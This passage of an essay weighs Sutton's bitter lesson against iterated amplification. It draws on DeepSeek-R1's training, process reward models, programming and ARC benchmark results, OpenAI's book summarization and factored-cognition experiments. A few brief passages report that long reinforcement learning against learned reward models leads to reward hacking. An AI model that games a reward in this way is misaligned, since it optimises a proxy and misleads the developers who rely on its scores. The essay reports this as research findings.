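Tree of Thoughts solved 74% of 100 relatively hard games of 24, while chain-of-thought prompting solved 4%. About 60% of the chain-of-thought attempts failed after the first equation, and the model had no way to go back. When Yao and colleagues gave chain-of-thought prompting 100 attempts at each game and counted any correct attempt as a success, it solved 49%, so extra computation alone doesn't account for the difference.

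Tree of Thoughts is only partly the kind of method Sutton warns against, because search is one of the two methods he recommends. The human contribution is the definition of a step, which Yao and colleagues had to choose separately for each task. A step was an equation in the Game of 24, a word in a crossword and a short plan in creative writing.

All three methods supplied structure while the model was answering and left its weights unchanged. They resemble amplification without distillation, so the fact that they were later overtaken doesn't show how well a model would do if it were trained on human decompositions.

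### How a reasoning model learns

OpenAI released o1, the first large reasoning model, in September 2024. DeepSeek gave a much fuller account of how to train such a model in *DeepSeek-R1*, which came out in January 2025 and appeared in *Nature* that September.

DeepSeek built DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a model with 671 billion parameters that had learned only to predict text. DeepSeek skipped the usual next stage, in which the model imitates solutions written by people, because its researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored. Instead, they gave the model problems in mathematics, programming and logic and rewarded correct final answers. A program compared each mathematical answer with the known one, or ran the model's code on test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, went to responses that kept the reasoning separate from the answer, but neither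 reward depended on how the model reasoned.

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares the model's attempts with one another. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and answer i earns a reward r_i. The algorithm then computes an "advantage" for each answer:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose the model gives 16 answers to a question and 4 are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, the rewards are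 the same and the model learns nothing from the question. The algorithm also limits how far the model can move from its earlier versions, which keeps training stable.

During training, the accuracy of DeepSeek's model on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work, go back and try other approaches, although nobody had shown it how. Taking the most common of 64 answers, a hand-designed way of using more computation, helped a model without this training far less. In DeepSeek's test, this method raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same exam only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

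DeepSeek's result depended on scale, as Sutton would expect. In early experiments, the same kind of training produced no meaningful improvement on AIME in models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, and substantial gains came only at 32 billion or more. The result also depended on human knowledge in the form of text. DeepSeek notes that its starting model had been trained on a large amount of mathematics and code, which let it produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

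R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to follow and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek tried to make the reasoning of its released model, DeepSeek-R1, easier to read. It first trained R1 on several thousand examples of conversational, human-like reasoning. After this stage, accuracy on AIME was only 59.0%, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. Further training raised it to 79.8%, slightly above R1-Zero, and R1 was much better at programming contests. But R1 scored 78.8% on a Chinese high-school mathematics olympiad, against R1-Zero's 88.1%, and 71.5% on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 75.8%. A separate reward for keeping to one language also lowered performance slightly. Making the reasoning readable came with small losses in performance, which varied by task.

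### What happened to feedback on each step

Results from 2022 and 2023 had made process-based training look at least as good as outcome-based training. On school mathematics problems, Uesato and colleagues found similar final-answer error rates for a model trained on outcomes (23.5%) and a model that imitated human solutions (22.3%). The quality of the working differed more. Among problems with a correct final answer, a model trained directly on final answers made a mistake in its working 12.4% of the time, against 3.8% for a model trained with feedback on each step. The human ratings behind these figures were noisy, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to trust the reasoning as well as the answer.

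*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) compared the two kinds of feedback again at OpenAI, with a stronger model, harder problems and much more human labour. People labelled 800,000 individual steps in about 75,000 solutions. The researchers used these labels to train a process reward model, a network that estimates the probability that each step is correct, and scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. For comparison, they trained an outcome reward model only on whether solutions reached the right answer.

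In the test, a third model wrote many solutions to each problem, and each reward model picked one. The process reward model's choice was correct on 78.2% of 500 competition problems. It beat the outcome reward model however many solutions there were to choose from, and the gap widened as the number grew, so in this setting extra computation favoured the method with more human judgment in it. The process reward model also did better on recent science and mathematics exams, by 72.9% to 63.8%. In a smaller experiment that trained both kinds of reward model on identical sets of solutions, feedback on steps was still better.

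But Lightman and colleagues deliberately didn't use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote the solutions. They used their reward model only to choose among finished answers. DeepSeek tried process reward models as a training signal and lists them among its failures. It gives three reasons. It is hard to define what counts as a step in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since models do this poorly and human labelling doesn't scale. And large-scale training against a learned reward model leads to reward hacking, so developers have to keep retraining the reward model.

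DeepSeek concluded that process reward models are good at ranking finished answers but bring too little benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning to justify the extra computation. This is compatible with Lightman and colleagues' findings, because a reward model can be accurate enough to choose among answers a language model already produces and still fail once the language model is trained to maximize its reward. However, DeepSeek reports no scores for its attempts and adds that its failures don't show that these approaches can't work.

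DeepSeek's other failure was Monte Carlo tree search, a method that AlphaGo made famous. DeepSeek prompted the model to divide its answers into marked parts, then searched over possible continuations using a model that estimated how promising each one was. It trained on the answers the search found and repeated the cycle, which is close to iterated amplification in form. The training stalled. Text has vastly more possible continuations than a chess position has moves, and when DeepSeek limited the number, the search could get stuck on mediocre answers. DeepSeek also struggled to train a model that could estimate the value of partial answers precisely. Since search is one of the methods Sutton favours, this failure fits his lesson less neatly than the failure of human step labels.

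In mathematics at least, researchers still train models to judge individual reasoning steps, but they now get the labels mostly from computation instead of from people. *LeanPRM* (2026) traces this change. Math-Shepherd (2023) estimated a step's quality from how often solutions sampled from that point reached the right answer. RL Tango (2025) trained a judge of steps directly on outcome rewards. *LeanPRM* takes its labels from Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a mathematical proof.

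### The hand-written strategy and o3

The closest direct comparison between designed structure and outcome-based training comes from OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). OpenAI entered a system called o1-ioi in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. It had the same ten hours as the human contestants to solve six problems, and could submit up to 50 programs for each. OpenAI built it by giving o1 further reinforcement learning on hard programming problems and then adding a hand-written procedure for choosing what to submit:

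1. Split each problem into the subtasks listed in the contest's scoring guide, and have the model write 10,000 programs for each one.
2. Have the model write 256 random test inputs for each subtask, and group together the programs that give the same outputs on all of them.
3. Score each group with a learned scoring function, with penalties for programs that fail tests and for each earlier submission from the group. OpenAI tuned the weights on problems from previous years.
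4. Submit programs from the best groups, taking the subtasks in turn from the hardest.

The system scored 213 out of 600 points, placing it in the 49th percentile. Submitting 50 randomly chosen programs per problem would have averaged 156 points, so the procedure added nearly 60 points. When OpenAI later allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The model could already write programs good enough for a gold medal, and the system's main weakness was identifying them.

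OpenAI later ran a version of o3, o1's successor, on the same six problems. It gave the model each whole problem in a single prompt, sampled 1,024 programs and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. It used no separate subtask prompts, groups or tuned weights. The o3 version scored 395.64, above the gold threshold, within the 50-submission limit.

OpenAI found that o3 had developed its own way to check its work. When a solution was hard to check, o3 often wrote a second, slower program that was simple enough to trust and compared the two programs' outputs on small inputs. The o1-ioi procedure also looked for agreement between programs, but OpenAI's engineers had designed that comparison.

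OpenAI also simulated contests on the programming site Codeforces, which gives competitors a rating:

| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without reasoning training | 808 |
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, trained model alone | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi, full hand-written strategy | 2214 |
| o3 | 2724 |

The hand-written strategy raised o1-ioi's rating by 407 points, about three times as much as the extra training on programming problems had. An engineer comparing the two in 2024 would have concluded that design was the better use of effort. o3 then beat the full system by 510 points, which matches Sutton's account of hand-built methods helping at first and later being overtaken.

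One limit of the comparison is that OpenAI ran o3 on the olympiad problems after the contest, using a later version of the model, with more recent training data, than the one it tested on Codeforces. OpenAI confirmed that the contest took place after the model's training cut-off and that the problems were not in the training data. The more serious limit is that o3 had much more training compute than o1, and OpenAI gives no score for o3 combined with the hand-written strategy. The results therefore show that a later model without the structure beat an earlier model with it, but not that the structure had become useless or would have held o3 back.

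### The Mathematical Olympiad and ARC-AGI-2

Google DeepMind moved from specialised systems to a general model at the International Mathematical Olympiad between 2024 and 2025. In 2024 two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal. People first translated the problems into Lean, and the systems needed up to three days for some of them. AlphaGeometry 2 also relied on a symbolic engine that derived geometric facts using hand-written rules. In 2025 a version of Google's general model Gemini read the problems and wrote its proofs in English within the contest's time limit. It scored 35 points, enough for gold.

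The earlier systems were only partly hand-structured, since AlphaProof had learned by reinforcement learning, with Lean checking its proofs. Google also gave the later system human help, in the form of a collection of good solutions and some general advice on approaching olympiad problems. Between the two years, Google dropped the translation into Lean and the special geometry engine, so the comparison supports a narrower claim than a contest between human knowledge and pure computation would.

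ARC-AGI-2 is a faster example. Each puzzle in this benchmark shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Such puzzles are easy for people and hard for AI systems. In the first large competition on the original ARC puzzles, in 2020, the best entries searched through chains of operations from hand-designed libraries.

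In early February 2026 Johan Land, an independent researcher, held the highest verified score on ARC-AGI-2. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes the system, which is built around existing models from several companies. It produces up to 29 candidate answers by having models reason in text, work from images or write code. If the early candidates agree, it stops to save money. Otherwise three judges each read all the candidates' reasoning together and choose two, and the system submits the two answers with the most votes. The system scored 72.9% at about $39 a puzzle, while the best single model, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 54.2%.

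Land had worked on his design for several months, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, a single model, passed his score within days. Deep Think may also rely on designed structure, since Google describes it as a mode that explores several lines of thought in parallel. As with o3, the result doesn't show what Land's procedure would have added to the newer model.

We can learn more about human decomposition from Land's failed experiments than from his final score. He tried prompts that told the models how to approach a puzzle, and he also had models refine their answers repeatedly. Both methods made the candidate answers more alike and lowered the score. His system gained from producing varied attempts and comparing them, which is a form of search.

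### Where designed structure still helps

Researchers kept using hand-written strategies for programming contests after o3. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 IOI with gpt-oss-120b. Their method generates many programs, groups them by behaviour, ranks the groups and submits from each in turn, much as o1-ioi did. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used up to 50 rounds for each subtask. In each round, the model wrote 40 new programs after seeing the official verdicts on its earlier submissions and useful ideas from subtasks it had already done well on. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (September 2026) combined reinforcement learning with another hand-designed loop, GenCorrect, for the 2025 and 2026 contests.

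These developers still use a good deal of structure two years after o1-ioi, so outcome-based training has not made it obsolete. But they also train their models on outcomes, and the loops mostly determine how many attempts the model makes, what feedback it sees and which programs to submit. The split into subtasks comes from the contest's scoring rules. The loops also turn extra computation into higher scores, which is what Sutton wants from a method, and they build in much less knowledge of how to solve a problem than Zhou and colleagues put into their examples for SCAN.

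Recent evidence for the importance of design comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive games whose rules the player must discover. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model, which differed because of the harness, the software that controls what a model sees and remembers from one request to the next. Astra scored 62.7% for about $26,000 with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9% for about $19,000 with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations.

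The technology news site TNW reports in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning turned off, 34 points higher than at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. TNW also corrected a comparison that it and many other outlets had printed, which set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Sol also improved with a change of harness. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its score tripled when OpenAI let it retain its reasoning and condense long conversations.

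Human engineering helped more here than a large increase in reasoning, which is a fair point against the bitter lesson. But the engineering gave the model a better memory but no theory of the games, so the model still had to work out how to play. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and developed its own shorthand for them. Competitors in 2020 had designed such languages by hand. The harness result shows that the software around a model can matter a great deal, but it is weak evidence that people should decide how a model divides up a problem.

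Formal mathematics has kept a more literal form of decomposition. Some systems that write proofs in Lean first propose lemmas, or intermediate results, and prove them one at a time. For DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025), DeepSeek used a general language model to sketch a proof as a series of smaller claims and a smaller model to prove each one. This is good evidence that splitting a problem remains useful even to strong models. But a model chooses the lemmas, and Lean checks the finished proof. A bad split can waste computation but can't make Lean accept a false proof, so nobody has to judge the split in advance.

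### Answers that a computer can check

Nearly all these successes depend on a reliable way to tell whether an answer is right. A program can run code against hidden tests or compare a number or grid with the correct answer, and Lean can check a formal proof. Olympiad proofs in ordinary language are a partial exception because expert graders have to read them, but mathematicians largely agree on what a correct proof is. A quick check lets a developer reward millions of attempts without understanding any of them. It also makes hand-designed search more useful, since a contest system that generates thousands of programs gains little unless it can pick out the good ones.

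DeepSeek says its method requires hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computation, and it expects machines to surpass people on any task that a verifier can evaluate effectively. It had no such verifier for tasks such as writing, so it used human-annotated data and a learned judge. It ran reinforcement learning on these tasks for only a few hundred steps, because longer training against the judge risked reward hacking. It describes the wider use of reinforcement learning on such tasks as an open challenge.

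This limits what the record can show about step 3 of the argument, that end-to-end training can do the same tasks as iterated amplification. The contests and puzzles show that people's ideas about how to solve a checkable problem quickly lose their value. They don't test amplification on questions without an answer key, such as which transit system to choose.

In *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can*, published in One Useful Thing, business-school professor Ethan Mollick gave the same office task to two AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Manus relied on hundreds of lines of instructions written by its developers, including how to make a to-do list. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent had been trained on the quality of finished work. Both produced a usable chart of the ratings of chess champions and chess computers, but ChatGPT agent found better sources. When Mollick asked for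 a spreadsheet, ChatGPT agent's version worked and Manus's had errors.

This was one request and one person's judgment, and Mollick wrote that he didn't know which agent was better overall. He expected ChatGPT agent to improve faster, because its developers can use more chips and examples, while Manus needs more careful handwork. But its developers also need someone who can say what a good sales report looks like, and Mollick left open whether organisations are too messy for this approach to work.

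## How has human-designed decomposition done when a model was trained on it?

Researchers have rarely trained a model on decompositions that people designed, so there is little direct evidence. Most of it comes from a set of toy tasks in 2018 and a 2021 project in which OpenAI trained GPT-3 to summarise novels. The method worked well on the toy tasks, but the book summaries, though usable, were well below what people write. Neither project measured how the method compares with end-to-end training as computation grows, which is the comparison needed to test Sutton's claim. Some indirect evidence comes from language models that summarise in pieces without special training, and from experiments in which groups of people split up a problem.

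### Five toy tasks

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five tasks, including the permutation task described earlier. In each task, the model X received a context, such as a network of points or a table of function values, and answered questions about it, while a hand-coded program took the place of the human H.

| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
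|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable that other variables define? | Find the values of those variables, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Permutation powering | Where does an item land after many applications of a permutation? | Halve the number of applications | 7,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that fit a pattern with blanks? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
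| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of linked points that contains x? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps separate two points in a network? | Find the first point on the route, ask for the distance from there, and add one | 24,000 |

The last column counts how many times the system consulted the program during training. Ordinary supervised learning, which is given the correct answers, needed tens of millions of examples to learn the same tasks. The difference is so large because the system consulted the program only to train the stand-in H'. X still had to train on a great many questions, but H' and copies of X answered them.

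Amplification saved expert effort but roughly doubled the computation per question. The system called X and H' between three and ten times to produce each answer, and X then trained on that answer about ten times, so producing the answers and training on them took roughly equal computation. Amplification also needed somewhat more training steps.

Errors could build up as questions got harder, because the composite of H' and X had to get several easier answers right to get a hard one right. If X answers each of two subquestions correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, the composite is right about 98% of the time. X was also a little less accurate than the composite it imitated. Christiano and colleagues found only a slight loss from one level of difficulty to the next, but their program had advantages a person would lack. It always got true answers when it looked up basic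 facts, and it returned a question mark when the subanswers contradicted one another.

Christiano and colleagues wrote that their experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks", or on whether a model could learn messy real-world decompositions. Their training questions also covered every subquestion the program would ask, whereas the designer of a realistic system would have to construct such a set. They expected that imitating a real person would take far more examples, and perhaps a high-quality language model.

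The toy tasks slightly support the bitter lesson's case for end-to-end training. Where correct answers were readily available, supervised learning reached the same result a little sooner, with half the computation. But the tasks are an easy test of human knowledge, because all five splitting rules were correct and complete. In Sutton's cases, researchers built in useful but partial knowledge, such as hand-designed features for recognising objects, and the gaps in it eventually held the systems back. People's ideas about how to plan a transit system certainly have such gaps, unlike a rule for halving the number of applications.

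### Summarising novels in pieces

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues on OpenAI's alignment team tried a harder task, using feedback from people to train GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. The team, which Paul Christiano co-managed, described its method as a version of iterated amplification with a fixed decomposition. Novels suited the purpose because people can't easily supervise summaries of them. A labeller needed more than 12 hours to read a book and over an hour to summarise it.

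GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at once (a token is a word or part of a word), so it couldn't read a novel whole. The system worked through each book as follows:

1. A program cut the text into passages of about 600 tokens, which gave about 200 passages for an average book.
2. The model summarised each passage. It also saw its own summaries of earlier passages, as many as would fit, so that it could follow the story.
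3. The program joined 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarised the joined text.
4. The program and the model repeated the merging until one summary remained, usually after three rounds.

Labellers gave feedback on the individual steps. They first wrote summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of the model's summaries. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which summary a labeller would prefer. They then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 to score well with the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Each summary, whether of a passage or of a merged text, received its own reward. Labellers judged it only against the text the model was given, so for a merge they read the lower-level summaries and not the book.

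Decomposing the task made feedback more than 50 times faster to collect. Wu and colleagues gathered on the order of 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons, and estimated that the same hours would have covered at most 2,000 whole books.

The final test used the 40 most popular books of 2020, which GPT-3 could not have seen in training. Two labellers read each book, each wrote a summary, and then rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. The best model, with 175 billion parameters, scored a 6 on over 5% of its summaries and a 5 on over 15%. Human summaries sometimes got those scores too, but were significantly better on average.

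With the human-designed decomposition held fixed, reinforcement learning on the labellers' comparisons beat simply imitating the labellers, and by a wider margin in the model with 175 billion parameters than in the one with 6 billion. Two model sizes can't establish a trend, but these results don't show the plateau that Sutton describes.

### Where the summaries lost quality

Whole-book summaries scored well below summaries of single passages or single merges. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate from one level to the next. A mistake in a passage summary enters the merge above it, and the model cannot go back and check the passage.

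Many of the mistakes came from missing context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. The model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. Labellers complained most often that the model confused characters and credited one with another's actions. The summaries also tended to read as lists of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

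A harder problem is that some details matter only in light of later ones. A clue in a mystery looks trivial until the solution, so a summary of chapter three can reasonably omit it. Love or resentment between two characters may build through dozens of small moments, each too minor for a chapter summary. Wu and colleagues thought a learned decomposition might ease some of these problems but perhaps not this one.

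A side experiment in "Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" suggests that summaries are much more useful when the model knows what to look for. It tested whether readers could answer questions about a book from its summary alone. They could fully answer 29 of 100 questions when the model's instructions included the question at every step, compared with 10 when they had ordinary summaries. The sample was small, the researchers judged the answers themselves, and the system had to work through the entire book again for each question. Still, the result points to a difference between two kinds of human decomposition. Cutting a text into equal pieces ignores the purpose of the task, while in iterated amplification the human chooses each subquestion with the main question in view, which should lose less relevant information.

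The model also did better on non-fiction. Of the 40 books, 6 were non-fiction, and all 6 were among the 11 with the best-rated model summaries. A history or memoir may be easier to divide cleanly into chapters than a plot is.

The most troubling result for amplification is that training on the upper levels of the tree didn't seem to help. Wu and colleagues trained first on the opening passages of books, then added the first merge, and finally trained on every level. The model trained only through the first merge summarized whole books about as well as the models trained on the full tree, and the last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it.

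Wu and colleagues suspected several causes. They had done little tuning of the largest models, and their training gave too much weight to merges compared with passages. They also found that labellers agreed with one another less when the summaries they had to work from were incoherent. They couldn't rule out a bug or bad luck. If disagreement among labellers was the main cause, it would be a general problem for the method, since human feedback would get noisier at the levels where the model is supposed to go beyond what a person can check directly. As a partial remedy, they proposed letting labellers consult the original text, perhaps with a model to answer their questions about it. They didn't try this because it would have needed more context than GPT-3 could handle and would have complicated the labellers' work.

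### What the book project left out

Wu and colleagues' book-summarization project provides limited evidence about the bitter lesson because it didn't compare decomposition with end-to-end training. They thought that training a model directly on whole books and whole summaries would probably have been infeasible with simple methods, because human reading would be expensive and the model would have to learn which parts of a very long text had earned it a good rating. They left the attempt to others.

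They also left out the distillation step for the task as a whole. No model learned to summarize a book directly, so the tree had to run every time. Distillation would have required a model with a very large context window and saved little computation, since most of the work was at the lowest level. But without it, the model always had to follow the tree, whereas Christiano had counted on the trained model being free to find its own way of doing a task.

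The closest comparison was with published results on BookSum, a collection of books with reference summaries. OpenAI's larger model beat the earlier systems on standard measures of similarity to the reference summaries. Its smaller model, with 6 billion parameters, scored about the same on word overlap as an 11-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on BookSum's own summaries, and clearly higher on a measure of similarity in meaning. The human-designed decomposition was competitive by the standards of 2021, when no model could have read these books in one pass.

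### Reading the whole text at once

That restriction has since loosened. *Evaluating Character Understanding of Large Language Models via Character Profiling* (2024) uses three methods to summarise novels. In hierarchical merging, the model summarises pieces of the book and merges the summaries, as GPT-3 did. In incremental updating, it summarises the opening and then revises that summary as it reads on. Models with a long enough context window can also summarise the book in one go.

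If the bitter lesson applies here, splitting a document should stop helping once a model can read the whole thing. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) tested this on US court documents and recent works of literature, using two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. The models weren't trained to summarise in pieces, so the results concern splitting itself, not training on it. The scores below come from PRISMA, which measures how well the facts in a summary match those in an expert-written one. Higher is better.

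| Model and texts | One pass | Pieces, then merge | Merge with source sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, legal | 42.7 | 45.5 | 47.5 |
| 8 billion parameters, books | 33.2 | 37.8 | 39.2 |
| 70 billion parameters, legal | 41.5 | 48.2 | 49.7 |
| 70 billion parameters, books | 35.2 | 42.2 | 45.6 |

Merging beat the single pass every time, and its lead was larger with the bigger model, rising from 2.8 to 6.7 points on legal texts and from 4.6 to 7.0 on books. Sutton's argument would lead one to expect the opposite.

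The comparison was uneven, though. Llama 3.1 can take in 128,000 tokens, but the legal documents averaged about 156,000 and the books about 133,000. Ou and Lapata cut off whatever didn't fit, so the model that was supposed to read the whole text often missed the end. They also point out that most language models, especially open ones, handle long inputs badly. Developers can improve this with further training.

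Merging did less well on other measures. AlignScore checks a summary against the source text instead of an expert's summary. The smaller model scored higher on it in one pass than with merging, by 79.3 to 72.9 on legal texts and 60.7 to 55.8 on books. With the larger model, the two methods scored almost the same. Merging seems to have helped the models cover more of what experts considered important without making them more accurate. Ou and Lapata also checked one novel by hand and found that 60.0% of the claims in the one-pass summary were correct, against 59.1% for merging. This fits the pattern, though one novel is very little evidence.

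Their remedy, in the last column of the table, restores some of what the model loses when the source is split. A separate program extracts key sentences from the source, and the model reads them alongside the summaries as it merges. In the hand-checked novel, this raised the share of correct claims to 72.7%. Replacing the summaries with the extracted sentences worked much worse, and on books the larger model's score fell to 23.5. The extracts contained too much incidental dialogue and description. Merging needs both the summaries and a way to look things up, which is close to what OpenAI's team had proposed for its labellers.

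### People working in pieces

A model that imitates a human-led composite can hardly do well if the composite does badly. Researchers can study without any AI whether a group of people can solve a hard problem when each person sees only a small part of it. Ought called this approach factored cognition and spent years studying it.

Andreas Stuhlmüller, who led Ought, explained in a talk, *Factored Cognition*, that the motive was to have people supervise how a system thinks as well as what it outputs. He noted that researchers were much less interested in this than in end-to-end training, which didn't surprise him, because a big part of AI's appeal is that nobody has to specify how to solve the problem. He said this a few months before Sutton published his essay.

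Ought's early experiments were small. Stuhlmüller acknowledged that the participants knew the research background, including what amplification was for, and planned longer experiments with paid contractors. LessWrong's *Ought* page lists reports on two later experiments.

In an experiment that Ought reported in 2020, people evaluated arguments about film reviews, each seeing a single step of an argument without the review or the other steps. The groups could catch some false claims this way, but participants disagreed a lot about whether a given step was valid, which made the method brittle even for short arguments. "Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" cited this work in calling it an open question how many natural tasks can be decomposed at all.

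The other experiment was a relay in which participants took ten-minute turns on mathematics problems and left notes for the next person. Some used their turns to clean up the notes and set out next steps. Some problems seemed unsolvable this way, however many people took part, because a newcomer to a hard problem can spend the whole turn catching up.

The relay is a very restricted form of factored cognition. People worked in a line, so nobody could send out several subquestions at once and combine the replies. There was no distillation, so people could pass on progress only through notes. The relay's difficulties are evidence about HCH more than about a model trained to approximate it.

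John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, made the general case against splitting problems in *Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment* (2022). Critics point to human institutions, which often coordinate badly even when their members mean well. Defenders question whether the same holds for HCH, a new kind of arrangement. Christiano and colleagues had already given reasons to expect it to do better than a human team. Each copy of X trains only to answer the question it receives, so nobody has to manage incentives, office politics or conflicting preferences. The copies can also work one after another, so it doesn't matter if a task is hard to do in parallel. Human organisations also outperform individuals in many fields.

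Critics answer that the units of HCH imitate people, so they will also copy whatever makes people bad at dividing work. The safety benefit comes from this imitation, since the system is supposed to do what people would do. The critics' argument seems right about habits of thought, such as a tendency to misread a colleague's question, but weaker about careers and rivalries, which depend on circumstances that a copy of a person doesn't share.

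Neither side can settle the matter from organisations alone, because amplification requires the group to do only slightly better than one copy of X, but to keep doing so as X improves. Ought's participants didn't improve from round to round, so its experiments couldn't show when the advantage runs out. Recent work with AI helpers has had mixed results. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found that people judged answers slightly more accurately when a model had divided the task for them, but corrected fewer of the model's own mistakes.

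### Training runs since 2021

OpenAI's book-summarization project is still the clearest public case of a large language model trained on a human-designed decomposition. It used GPT-3, which is far behind current models. The reasoning models o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were trained mainly on outcomes. DeepSeek's stalled tree search and its theorem prover came closer to amplification, but in both a model chose how to break up the work.

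The public record doesn't show that developers tried human decomposition at scale and dropped it because it did worse than the alternatives. Companies may have run trials that they never published, and smaller groups may have run some that attracted little notice. The original reasons for splitting up the work have also weakened for some tasks. OpenAI's team cut up novels partly because GPT-3 couldn't take in a whole one, and developers whose models have longer context windows no longer have to. For mathematics and programming, developers could rely on automatic checks, so they had little reason to pay people to design another training signal.

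A fair test of step 4 would train two copies of one model on the same task with the same amount of computation, one on answers from a human-led composite and the other on final results. It would repeat this at several model sizes to see whether the gap between the copies widened. The task would also need an answer key for scoring that could be hidden from the first copy. The 2018 toy tasks had this design, but at a single size and with splitting rules that left nothing out. The book project had a realistic task and two sizes, but no second copy for comparison.

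## Does amplification also gain from more compute?

Step 2 of the argument is that amplification builds in human knowledge. A defender can reply that it also uses search and learning, the two families of methods Sutton recommends. The amplification step is a form of search, since it uses extra computation on a question to get a better answer, and the distillation step is a form of learning. Amplification should therefore improve with more computation, as game-playing programs did. The defender can add that the human way of splitting tasks shapes only the training data and doesn't remain in the finished model.

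### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

The reply is older than Sutton's essay. Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, made the comparison the day after DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it works. A neural network looks at the board and produces p, a probability for each possible move, and v, a forecast of who will win. Training repeats the following cycle:

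1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation follows a line of play some way ahead and uses the network to judge the position it reaches. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions, and that earlier simulations have rarely tried.
2. The number of times the search tried each move gives a new set of probabilities, π, which usually picks much stronger moves than p does.
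3. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. Training moves p closer to π and v closer to z, and the improved network guides the next round of searches.

Suppose the network thinks two moves equally good, and the search tries one 1,200 times and the other 400 times. At the simplest setting, π is 0.75 and 0.25, and training shifts the network's 0.5 and 0.5 toward those numbers. The quantity that training minimises is:

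l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the winner. The second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's. The third discourages very large weights, θ, to prevent overfitting.

In Christiano's terms, tree search amplifies the network and training distils the result. AlphaGo Zero heads toward a fixed point, a way of playing that more search wouldn't change. Christiano hoped researchers could find a way to improve any policy (a system's way of choosing actions or answers) while keeping its aims intact, and then run the same loop. He didn't think tree search toward a simple real-world goal would qualify, but he thought letting a well-meaning policy "think longer" might.

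| | AlphaGo Zero | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Fast model | The network's move probabilities | X's direct answer |
| Amplification | 1,600 simulations guided by the network | H, or the stand-in H', questions copies of X and combines the answers |
| Distillation | The network learns to match the search | X learns to match the combined answer |
| Starting point | Random play | Random answers from X |
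| Outside result | The winner of each game | None |

Christiano writes that AlphaGo Zero searches "once" it has learned p and v, which makes the learning sound like an earlier stage. In DeepMind's paper, the network starts from random weights, and search is part of training from the first game. This is closer than Christiano's version to amplification, where X also learns while the composite is still improving.

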